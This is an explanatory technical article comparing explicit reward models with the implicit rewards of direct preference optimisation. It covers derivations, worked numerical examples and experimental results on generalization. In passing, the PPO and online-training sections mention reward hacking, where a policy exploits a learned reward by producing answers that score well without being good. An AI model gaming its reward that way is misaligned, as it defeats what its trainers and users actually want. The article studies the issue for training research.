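# Implicit and explicit reward models in preference-based fine-tuning of language models and robots

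## What are explicit and implicit reward models?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model or a robot controller. People, or another model standing in for them, mark the better of two pieces of behaviour, and training then makes behaviour like it more probable. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula. Every version has to turn these comparisons into a number, called a reward, that training can increase. An explicit reward model is a separate network that computes this number. An implicit reward comes from the model being trained and measures how much that model's probabilities have changed since preference tuning began.

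In summarisation, a standard language example, a model reads a long forum post and writes two summaries. One gives the main point, the other rambles, and a labeller picks the first. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used summarisation as one of its tasks. An example for robots is the backflip. There is no obvious formula for a good backflip in terms of joint angles and velocities, but anyone can watch two short clips of a simulated robot and pick the one that looks more like a flip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used about an hour of such choices to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Its experiments on simulated robots and Atari games were the first to show preference learning working with deep neural networks on complex tasks. Researchers later applied the method to language models,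 where it is now best known.

### Policies, pairs and data

A *policy* is the model that tuning changes. Given a *state*, it assigns a probability to each possible *action*. For a robot, the state is a reading of its joints and cameras, and the action is a motor command. For a language model, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) takes the state to be the prompt plus the text so far, and the action to be the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A language model's choice of token fully determines the next state, because the token is added to the end of the text, whereas the state after a robot closes its gripper also depends on factors outside the policy, such as friction and the object's weight. A complete answer is a chain of actions, and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which takes little compute to calculate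 for any answer, including one the policy didn't write.

A *preference pair* consists of two items and a label for the better one. In language, the items are usually two whole answers to the same prompt. Robot behaviour lasts longer, so people compare *segments*, which are short stretches of states and actions. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors clips of one to two seconds, and each choice took them three to five seconds on average. The two clips generally began in different states, since the method does not assume that anyone can reset the robot to a chosen state. Two answers to one prompt always share a starting point, which matters for the algebra below.

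Preference tuning usually starts from a model that has already been trained. A language model is first pretrained on a large body of text, then learns to imitate good answers through *supervised fine-tuning*. A robot policy learns to imitate recorded actions through *behaviour cloning*. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) applied the same order to games, training agents to imitate human play before training them on preferences. An agent that explores at random reaches few interesting situations, which leaves the human judge with only dull clips to compare. The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the policy from just before preference tuning.

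*Offline training* uses a fixed set of behaviour, and *online training* uses fresh behaviour that the policy generates as it changes. The human labels in online training may or may not be fresh too. Christiano and colleagues kept sending clips of the current policy to human judges, so both the behaviour and the labels were fresh, and they found that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. With language models, developers usually collect human labels once, train a reward model on them, and use that model to score the fresh answers without any new human judgement.

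### The explicit route: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

Human choices are noisy, and both kinds of reward handle the noise with the same assumption, the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each item a hidden reward $r$ and sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Here that number is the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They calculate the reward for a robot segment by adding up the rewards of its steps. They also assume a 10% chance that the human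 answers at random, because people still make occasional mistakes when the better clip is obvious.

An explicit reward model for text usually begins as a copy of the language model after supervised fine-tuning. The network turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a long vector of numbers, the *hidden representation* $h_{x,y}$, and a language model ordinarily converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. The reward model has a *linear head* instead, a single vector $u$ of learned weights. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*,

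$$r_\phi(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle,$$

which is one number per answer. Training adjusts $u$ and the network beneath it to minimise the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the preference pairs. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. It is an ordinary classification problem, and the reward model need not match the policy in size. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, cite an early system with 6 billion parameters in the reward model and 175 billion in the policy.

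A reward model by itself changes no behaviour. A further stage has to train the policy to score well on it, and the whole procedure goes by the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Some writers count every form of preference tuning as RLHF; here it means only the two-stage procedure. The policy $\pi$ has to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

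The *KL penalty* at the end lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over answers that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

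Choosing a token is a discrete step, so the gradient of the reward cannot pass back through the sampled text. The usual solution is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the score. PPO then raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse, while limiting the size of each update. The policy then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, stress how complex this process is. The policy must keep generating answers throughout training, several settings are sensitive, and engineers have to watch for reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being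 good. Christiano and colleagues used a different algorithm from the same family for their simulated robots, and they kept refitting the reward model to new comparisons while the policy trained.

### The implicit route: direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective and solves the reinforcement-learning stage on paper. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

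$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new policy

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The *partition function* $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer and makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise can be written in terms of $\pi^*$ as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It is the reference policy with the probability of each answer multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then rescaled.

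Earlier work already had this formula, but it is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is so expensive to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the same $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in each reward and subtracts out. What remains is the chance of a human preference in terms of two policies and nothing else. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the labels gives the DPO loss:

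$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, in place of the linear head's output. Razin and colleagues point out that an explicit and an implicit reward model can share the same data, loss and starting network, and differ only in how they compute the score. DPO does fit a reward, and Lambert warns in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* against the common misreading that it trains a policy without one. The network that represents the reward is also the optimal policy for it, so no second stage is needed.

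Rafailov and colleagues prove that a log-ratio of probabilities is, in theory, a general enough form for a reward. Two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt are equivalent, because they predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Each set of equivalent rewards has exactly one member in log-ratio form, provided that the reference policy gives every answer a nonzero probability.

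In this example, $\beta = 0.1$, the default value of Rafailov and colleagues. The preferred answer has log-probability $-20$ under the current policy and $-22$ under the reference policy. The rejected answer has log-probabilities $-25$ and $-23$, respectively.

| | Policy | Reference | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −20 | −22 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected answer | −25 | −23 | −2 | −0.2 |

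The rewards differ by 0.4, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$, and the loss is $-\log 0.60 \approx 0.51$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero, the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The policy has therefore learned only a little about this pair, although the preferred answer is already about 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 7.4 times less likely. To predict the preference with 90% confidence at this $\beta$, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities would have to shift by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. This is more plausible than it sounds for answers of a hundred tokens or more, because the shift is spread over all the tokens.

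The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong ordering. This weight is about 0.40 in the worked case, and it shrinks towards zero as the implicit reward favours the preferred answer more strongly.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer had dropped to $-24$ and that of the rejected one to $-29$. The implicit rewards would be $-0.2$ and $-0.6$, and the loss would again be 0.51, although the policy had become less likely to produce the preferred answer. According to Lambert, DPO shows this pattern in practice, with both probabilities falling and the rejected one falling further. The lost probability moves to other answers, possibly ones that no labeller saw.

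DPO involves no sampling during training, which largely explains its popularity. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the language models trained with DPO or a variant. The derivation does not carry over directly to robots, because two segments that begin in different states have different partition functions, which no longer cancel. Contrastive preference learning, explained in a later section, avoids this problem.

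### When should both routes reach the same policy?

The algebra suggests that RLHF and DPO are equivalent. Shi and colleagues prove that the two methods reach the same best possible value given unlimited data, exact optimisation, and networks that can represent both the true reward and the optimal policy. Any of these conditions can fail, and so can the underlying Bradley-Terry model.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that the Bradley-Terry model is reasonable for labels pooled across many raters, who may want different things. If it is not, both methods would do worse, since both fit that model. The assumption therefore matters more for whether the methods reach the right policy than for whether they reach the same one.

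The limits of the policy class are a more serious threat to the equivalence. The derivation assumed that $\pi$ could be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some of them. Gopalan and colleagues construct a small case in which DPO fails for this reason, even with unlimited, clean data. Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta = 0$ all three are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely, and no setting favours both over C. Now suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data are between A and C. People mostly prefer A, so the loss pushes $\theta$ up, and B, the best answer, becomes the least likely. With $\beta = 2$, $\theta$ settles near 0.5 and the average reward falls from 2 before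 training to about 1.88. An explicit reward model with an independent score for each answer would recover the true rewards from the same comparisons, and the reinforcement-learning stage would then lower $\theta$.

The toy example is extreme, with one parameter and badly lopsided data, but Shi and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward class is too small, DPO has the advantage, because RLHF then optimises against a distorted target that DPO never builds. When both are too small, either method can do better, unless the two classes have matching capacity, in which case the results are equal.

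*Coverage* is the extent to which the data includes the behaviour that the tuned policy will produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods like DPO need global coverage to reach the optimal policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, which is a weaker condition. This is partly because RLHF applies the KL penalty to answers that the policy has just produced, so it immediately penalises drift towards unfamiliar answers. The DPO loss is computed only on the answers in the data set and does not directly penalise drift elsewhere.

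Swamy and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO return the same policy from any data set, however small or patchy, if three conditions hold: the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions, optimisation is exact, and the policy class contains the fitted optimum. The two methods then make the same mistakes, so online samples give RLHF no advantage. Both methods need good coverage and unlimited data to reach the best policy, but they can agree with each other without either. Real training meets none of the three conditions exactly. A later section covers how many pairs each method needs in practice.

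Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose one more condition, a good enough reference policy. Suppose that the true rewards of two answers differ by 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy then shifts the log-probability gap by 4 in favour of the better answer. If the reference policy favoured the worse answer by 6, the optimal policy still favours it by 2. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in such cases. This looks too strong as a claim about the optimum, because the formula for $\pi^*$ holds whichever answer the policy favours, and with unlimited data the DPO loss has its minimum at the same gap. They acknowledge that RLHF also ends up favouring the worse answer here. They are right to warn, though, that the DPO loss can keep falling on a pair that the policy still ranks wrongly, because the loss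 measures improvement over the reference policy.

These conditions concern two idealised methods, but the methods compared in experiments differ in more than the form of their reward. In the usual comparison, PPO uses an explicit reward, newly generated answers and a reinforcement-learning optimiser, while DPO uses an implicit reward, a fixed data set and a supervised loss. A win for PPO therefore does not show that explicit rewards are better, since the data or the optimiser could be responsible. These effects are even harder to separate on a physical robot, because collecting new behaviour takes time on the hardware and many experimenters will do without it.

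Mixed designs can partly separate these factors. Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but applies it to new answers from the current policy. Swamy and colleagues used it to hold the optimiser constant. They sampled 25 answers per prompt, ranked them with an explicit reward model, and trained on the top and bottom answers with the same DPO loss they used offline. The online run still differs from the offline one in both the freshness of the answers and the use of an explicit model to label them. Readers need to check which factors a comparison like this varied before crediting the reward for the result.

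The effect of the reward's form is easiest to isolate when no policy is trained afterward. Researchers can train an explicit and an implicit reward model from the same network on the same preference pairs, then compare their *ranking accuracy*, the share of unseen pairs in which a model scores the preferred item higher. This test does not show whether using the more accurate model for training would also produce a better policy.

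## Which kind of reward ranks unseen language-model answers more accurately, and why?

Explicit reward models usually rank unseen answers more accurately than implicit ones. Their lead is small or absent when the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, and it grows when the prompts, the wording or the model that wrote the answers change. Most of the exceptions are in mathematics and code. Researchers disagree about why explicit models usually do better.

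### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They started from three instruction-following language models with about 2 or 7 billion parameters (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B). From each model they trained explicit and implicit rewards, each on one of three sources of preference pairs: UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged answers from several language models; HH-RLHF, in which people chose between an assistant's replies; and Chatbot Arena, in which users chose between two models they had talked to side by side. They then used each reward to rank the answers in held-out pairs from its own source and in pairs from five other sources, including summaries of Reddit posts and long answers that drew on web searches.

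The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on familiar data, which is no better than chance, and in more than 90% of those on the other sources. On those other sources, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Training source | Same source, explicit | Same source, implicit | Other sources, explicit | Other sources, implicit |
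|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 65.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 63.1 |

Both kinds of reward often lose more than 10 points of accuracy on data unlike their training data. The difference between them is small compared with that loss, but consistent. When trained on Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one on pairs similar to its training data, but still less accurate on other pairs.

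A new source changes both the prompts and the answers, so Lin and colleagues also varied them one at a time with Gemma-2B. They changed only the answers by keeping the UltraFeedback prompts and having versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, with the same group of labellers judging both. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests. The implicit reward sometimes did better when a new source resembled the training source. After training on Chatbot Arena, for example, the implicit version of Gemma-2B was about 1 point more accurate on Nectar, another chat collection.

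Accuracy on unfamiliar answers matters when a reward has to label new text, as in *iterative DPO*, a form of online DPO that works in rounds. Lin and colleagues had the policy write eight answers to each prompt in a new set, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest for the next round. They trained Gemma-2B for two rounds with an explicit reward as the labeller and, separately, for two rounds with the implicit reward of its own DPO policy. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's, with a correction for the tendency of longer answers to win. Gemma-2B won 5.88% of these comparisons before preference tuning and 10.09% after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds raised this to 13.86% with the explicit labeller and 11.13% with the implicit one. This is one small model on one benchmark, but the explicit reward's modest advantage in ranking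 seems to have produced a visibly better policy.

### How one update affects other answers

Lin and colleagues report that the two kinds of reward fit their training pairs about equally well, so the gap in accuracy on unseen answers must come from how training on one pair changes the reward of other answers. Razin and colleagues derived this change for a single gradient step. To keep the mathematics manageable, they froze every layer except the last.

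For an explicit reward, the last layer is the linear head $u$. Suppose that the step uses a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$. The reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ then changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the current reward assigns to the wrong ordering of the training pair. The words of $\bar y$ affect this expression only through its hidden representation. Pretrained networks tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so an answer that means roughly the same as $y_w$ gains reward even if the two share no words.

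An implicit reward has a different last layer, the *unembedding matrix* $U$. It holds one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the hidden representation gives that token's score, and the *softmax* function turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Answers that are a single token long show what follows. The log-probability of token $y$ is

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \langle U_y, h_x\rangle - \log\sum_{v}\exp\langle U_v, h_x\rangle .$$

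The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for every answer to the prompt. The preference loss subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, so the sum cancels:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\langle U_{y_w}-U_{y_l},\,h_x\rangle - \beta\,\langle U^{0}_{y_w}-U^{0}_{y_l},\,h_x\rangle ,$$

where $U^0$ is the matrix before training. Only the rows of the preferred and the rejected token appear in this formula, so the gradient changes those two rows and no others. Now take two tokens that were never answers in the training data. Their rows stay where they began, and so does the difference between their rewards, which was zero at the start. The implicit reward cannot tell them apart however long training lasts, and its accuracy on such pairs stays at 0.5. An explicit reward can still rank them correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones in the same direction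 as they did in training.

Suppose a prompt invites agreement and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3, "no" 0.1 and "never" 0.1. The training data label "yes" as preferred to "no", and one training step raises the score of "yes" by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and lowers the score of "no" by the same amount. The logarithm of the softmax sum then rises by about $0.5\varepsilon - 0.1\varepsilon = 0.4\varepsilon$, so each token's log-probability changes by the change in its own score minus about $0.4\varepsilon$.

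| Answer | In the training pair? | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | preferred | $+\varepsilon$ | $+0.6\varepsilon$ |
| no | rejected | $-\varepsilon$ | $-1.4\varepsilon$ |
| certainly | no | 0 | $-0.4\varepsilon$ |
| never | no | 0 | $-0.4\varepsilon$ |

Under the implicit reward, "certainly" has become a worse answer and now scores the same as "never", even though "certainly" means the same as the preferred answer.

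The result is less clear-cut for longer answers, which share some tokens and differ in others. The general formula of Razin and colleagues pairs each token of the new answer with each token of the training answers. When two tokens match and their contexts have similar representations, the new answer's reward moves in the same direction as the training answer's. When the tokens differ, the reward can move in the opposite direction, most strongly if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms. Real training changes the whole network, including the hidden representations, so unseen words need not stay exactly tied. The proof therefore establishes only a tendency, and experiments are needed to measure its strength in practice.

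### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

Razin and colleagues began with a simple test in which the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred answers always agreed. They trained four language models of roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a few hand-written answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", preferred over "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers substituted paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward's accuracy dropped to about 0.02.

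That is far below the 0.5 of the one-token theorem, which is also the accuracy of random guessing. The implicit reward put nearly every pair in the wrong order. The wording probably contributed, since all the preferred paraphrases open with "My", and in the training data only rejected answers did. The result is good evidence that implicit rewards react to particular tokens, but it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary paraphrase would reduce their accuracy.

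For a more realistic test, the researchers trained six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The training data was either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. After training, both kinds of reward ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat test answers and translated them into French and Spanish, which changed the tokens but largely kept the meaning. Other test pairs came from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models with sections on chat, safety, maths and code. The table gives average accuracies.

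| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics pairs | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The RewardMATH results fit the theory best. Both rewards were almost perfect on familiar problems, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the implicit reward's accuracy fell to near chance while the explicit reward's accuracy did not fall.

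The UltraFeedback results are harder to interpret. The explicit reward was more accurate on reworded answers, but rewording lowered its accuracy by 0.087, compared with 0.044 for the implicit reward. On the English paraphrases alone, each lost about 0.07. Rewording therefore did not widen the gap, which was already 0.106 on the original answers. Razin and colleagues reply that held-out pairs from the same source are themselves a mild change of wording, since they resemble the training pairs in content but use different tokens. This is plausible, but it means that a gap on either familiar or reworded data would support the theory.

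They also tested two other possible causes of the explicit model's advantage, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An explicit reward is normally computed from only the representation at the end of an answer, while an implicit one depends on the representations along the way, which may mislead because the answer is not yet complete. The advantage remained when they averaged over all the representations in the explicit model, and when they dropped the reference policy from the implicit reward. The pattern also held at other learning rates and values of $\beta$.

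In the same experiments, explicit rewards also separated the two answers in a pair more widely than implicit rewards did. On familiar UltraFeedback pairs, the separation was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit rewards and 0.81 for implicit ones. Earlier theory by some of the same researchers links wider separation to faster progress in reinforcement learning.

The implicit reward tended to do better than the explicit one in new domains. After training on chat, it scored 0.737 against 0.513 on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and 0.830 against 0.754 on its code pairs, though the two tied on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, it scored 0.740 against 0.604 on code, while both were slightly worse than chance on chat. Sensitivity to tokens may explain why the explicit reward has no special advantage in a new domain, but it does not explain why the implicit one should do better, which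 Razin and colleagues leave open. Oddly, the implicit reward also ranked RewardBench's mathematics pairs much better after training on chat than after training on mathematics.

The implicit reward's advantage in new domains may not be general either. Lin and colleagues also used RewardBench, and their Gemma-2B models gave mixed results on its reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code. When the models were trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%, the opposite of the ranking Razin and colleagues found. The implicit reward scored higher after training on Chatbot Arena, with 73.6% against 62.0%.

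The two groups also disagree about familiar data, even though Lin is an author of both papers. Lin and colleagues found a tie overall, while Razin and colleagues found the explicit reward ahead in every comparison on UltraFeedback, by 10.6 points on average. The results are closer when the training source is the same. On UltraFeedback alone, Lin and colleagues also found the explicit reward ahead by 2.7 and 2.6 points for the two Gemma models, with a tie for Mistral. The amount of training data may explain the remaining difference. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 samples for one or two passes, and Razin and colleagues on 2,000 pairs for five. A small data set leaves more words unseen, which should hurt an implicit reward if the token-level account is right. But the models and the tuning of the settings also differed, so this comparison cannot show that the amount of data made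 the difference.

### Is generating harder than judging?

A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model is also a generator, so raising the reward of a good answer means raising the probability of generating it. In many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. If an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good answers in order to recognise them, it should rank answers less accurately than a network trained only to score them.

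*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that generating high-quality answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and that fitting the DPO objective takes a larger model than fitting an explicit reward. It also attributes the difficulty to inefficient learning through the softmax, since vocabularies are large and most tokens are rare. It proposes removing the softmax and its logarithm from the implicit reward and using the raw token scores. According to the paper, this improves the reward model and could help methods such as PRIME, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that relies on implicit rewards.

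Razin and colleagues answer the argument about generation with a theorem. An implicit reward measures how far an answer's probability has moved from its value under the reference policy, so a correct answer can score well and still be extremely unlikely. If training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaves the incorrect ones alone, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, then every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one by exactly $\delta$. The total probability of producing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 148 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. A model that had one chance in a trillion of writing a correct solution would now have about one in 7 billion, even though it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

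The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training finds it. To test this, the researchers used *Hamiltonian cycles*, which are routes through a graph, or network of points, that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy because it only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link, but there is no known fast way to find a route in general. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 graphs of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward picked the valid route with an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the explicit reward. When the implicit model wrote its own route for each graph in the training and test sets, none was correct.

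This refutes the strong claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can judge. The weaker claim, that the double role makes learning harder for ordinary prose, is still somewhat plausible, because the cycle task may be unusually easy for implicit rewards. An invalid step is visible at the token where it occurs, which suits a reward that is summed over tokens. Every answer also uses the same ten numbers, so no test answer contains an unseen word. On the token-level account, an implicit reward should do well under these conditions.

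The claim about model size is harder to reconcile with the experiments on chat and mathematics. Both kinds of reward fitted the training pairs almost perfectly there, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why the implicit reward did worse on those data. Capacity could still matter with larger data sets, or when the policy class is too small to represent the true reward, as in the three-answer case of Gopalan and colleagues.

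Another experiment by Razin and colleagues suggests that the softmax alone is unlikely to explain the implicit reward's lower accuracy. They trained a *generative* explicit reward, which shows the language model the prompt and answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. This reward uses the same vocabulary and softmax as an implicit one, yet it performed like the ordinary explicit reward, scoring 0.714 on familiar UltraFeedback pairs and 0.666 on the reworded ones. After training on RewardMATH, it scored 0.918 on the other mathematics pairs, where the implicit reward scored 0.515. The main difference seems to be that the generative reward always scores the word "Yes", whatever words the answer contains.

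Removing the softmax sum, the proposed remedy, would not help in the one-token example. The sum already cancels there, so the loss would not change and "certainly" would still score the same as "never". Removing it could matter more for longer answers, because their sums differ after the answers diverge. The token-level account is the better-supported explanation of ranking accuracy. Whether generation is harder than judging is a separate question, though it may still matter for the quality of the policies that RLHF and DPO produce, as Swamy and colleagues argue.

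### A test of changing preferences

In the benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the right answer depends on the request, whereas in most benchmarks one answer counts as better for everybody. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, such as terse and formal or chatty and long. A model then wrote a separate prompt for each answer that only that answer suited. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery goes with a short formal answer, and a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop goes with a casual one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which test whether the ranking stays the same when the request is reworded.

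Each of the four answers is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward that favoured a certain style regardless of the prompt would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right. The implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B-DPO, an openly available model, got 55.4% right, and the explicit reward model from the same family got 62.7%. The implicit reward ranked the right answer first among all four 31.1% of the time and the explicit one 39.3%, compared with 25% by chance.

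These figures agree with the earlier finding that explicit rewards generalize better to unfamiliar data. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because the two Tulu models are finished products. They share a base model, but their training was less closely matched than that of the models Razin and colleagues compared. Even explicit rewards are not very accurate. The best of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested was explicit, and it ranked about 70% of pairs correctly.

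### Scoring the steps of an argument

Implicit rewards have one attraction that ranking whole answers does not show. In mathematics it is useful to know which step of a solution went wrong, and a *process reward model* gives a score to each step. Training an explicit one usually takes labels for individual steps, which are expensive. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it appears to supply these scores for free:

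$$r(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$. Developers can train the total reward on whether the final answer was right, then read off each step's share. They can also update such a reward with few resources as the policy changes, which matters in online training.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training constrains only the total reward for a solution. If a correct solution has five steps and a total reward of 2, each step might contribute 0.4, or the phrase that introduces the final answer might contribute the whole 2 and the reasoning nothing. Both satisfy the training loss equally well. The model can therefore attach reward to formatting or to any other feature that happens to accompany correct answers, and the step scores then become unreliable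 when solutions come in another format.

Their remedy keeps the log-ratio and changes the training target. For every partial solution, they average the log-ratio per token up to that point and train this average to predict whether the complete solution is correct. A mistake should then lower the predicted chance of success. The same partial solution may lead to a correct answer in one sample and an incorrect one in another, so over many samples the label reflects how likely that beginning is to succeed, not whether each step in it is correct.

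The test used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in mathematical reasoning. On an F1 scale of 0 to 100, an implicit reward trained with DPO scored 27.8, one trained only on the correctness of final answers scored 25.4, and the new version scored 39.1. The differences were much smaller when the task was to pick the best of several complete solutions, with accuracies of 25.1%, 26.3% and 28.1%. This pattern would be expected if the older methods had learned a passable total reward for each solution but divided it badly among the steps.

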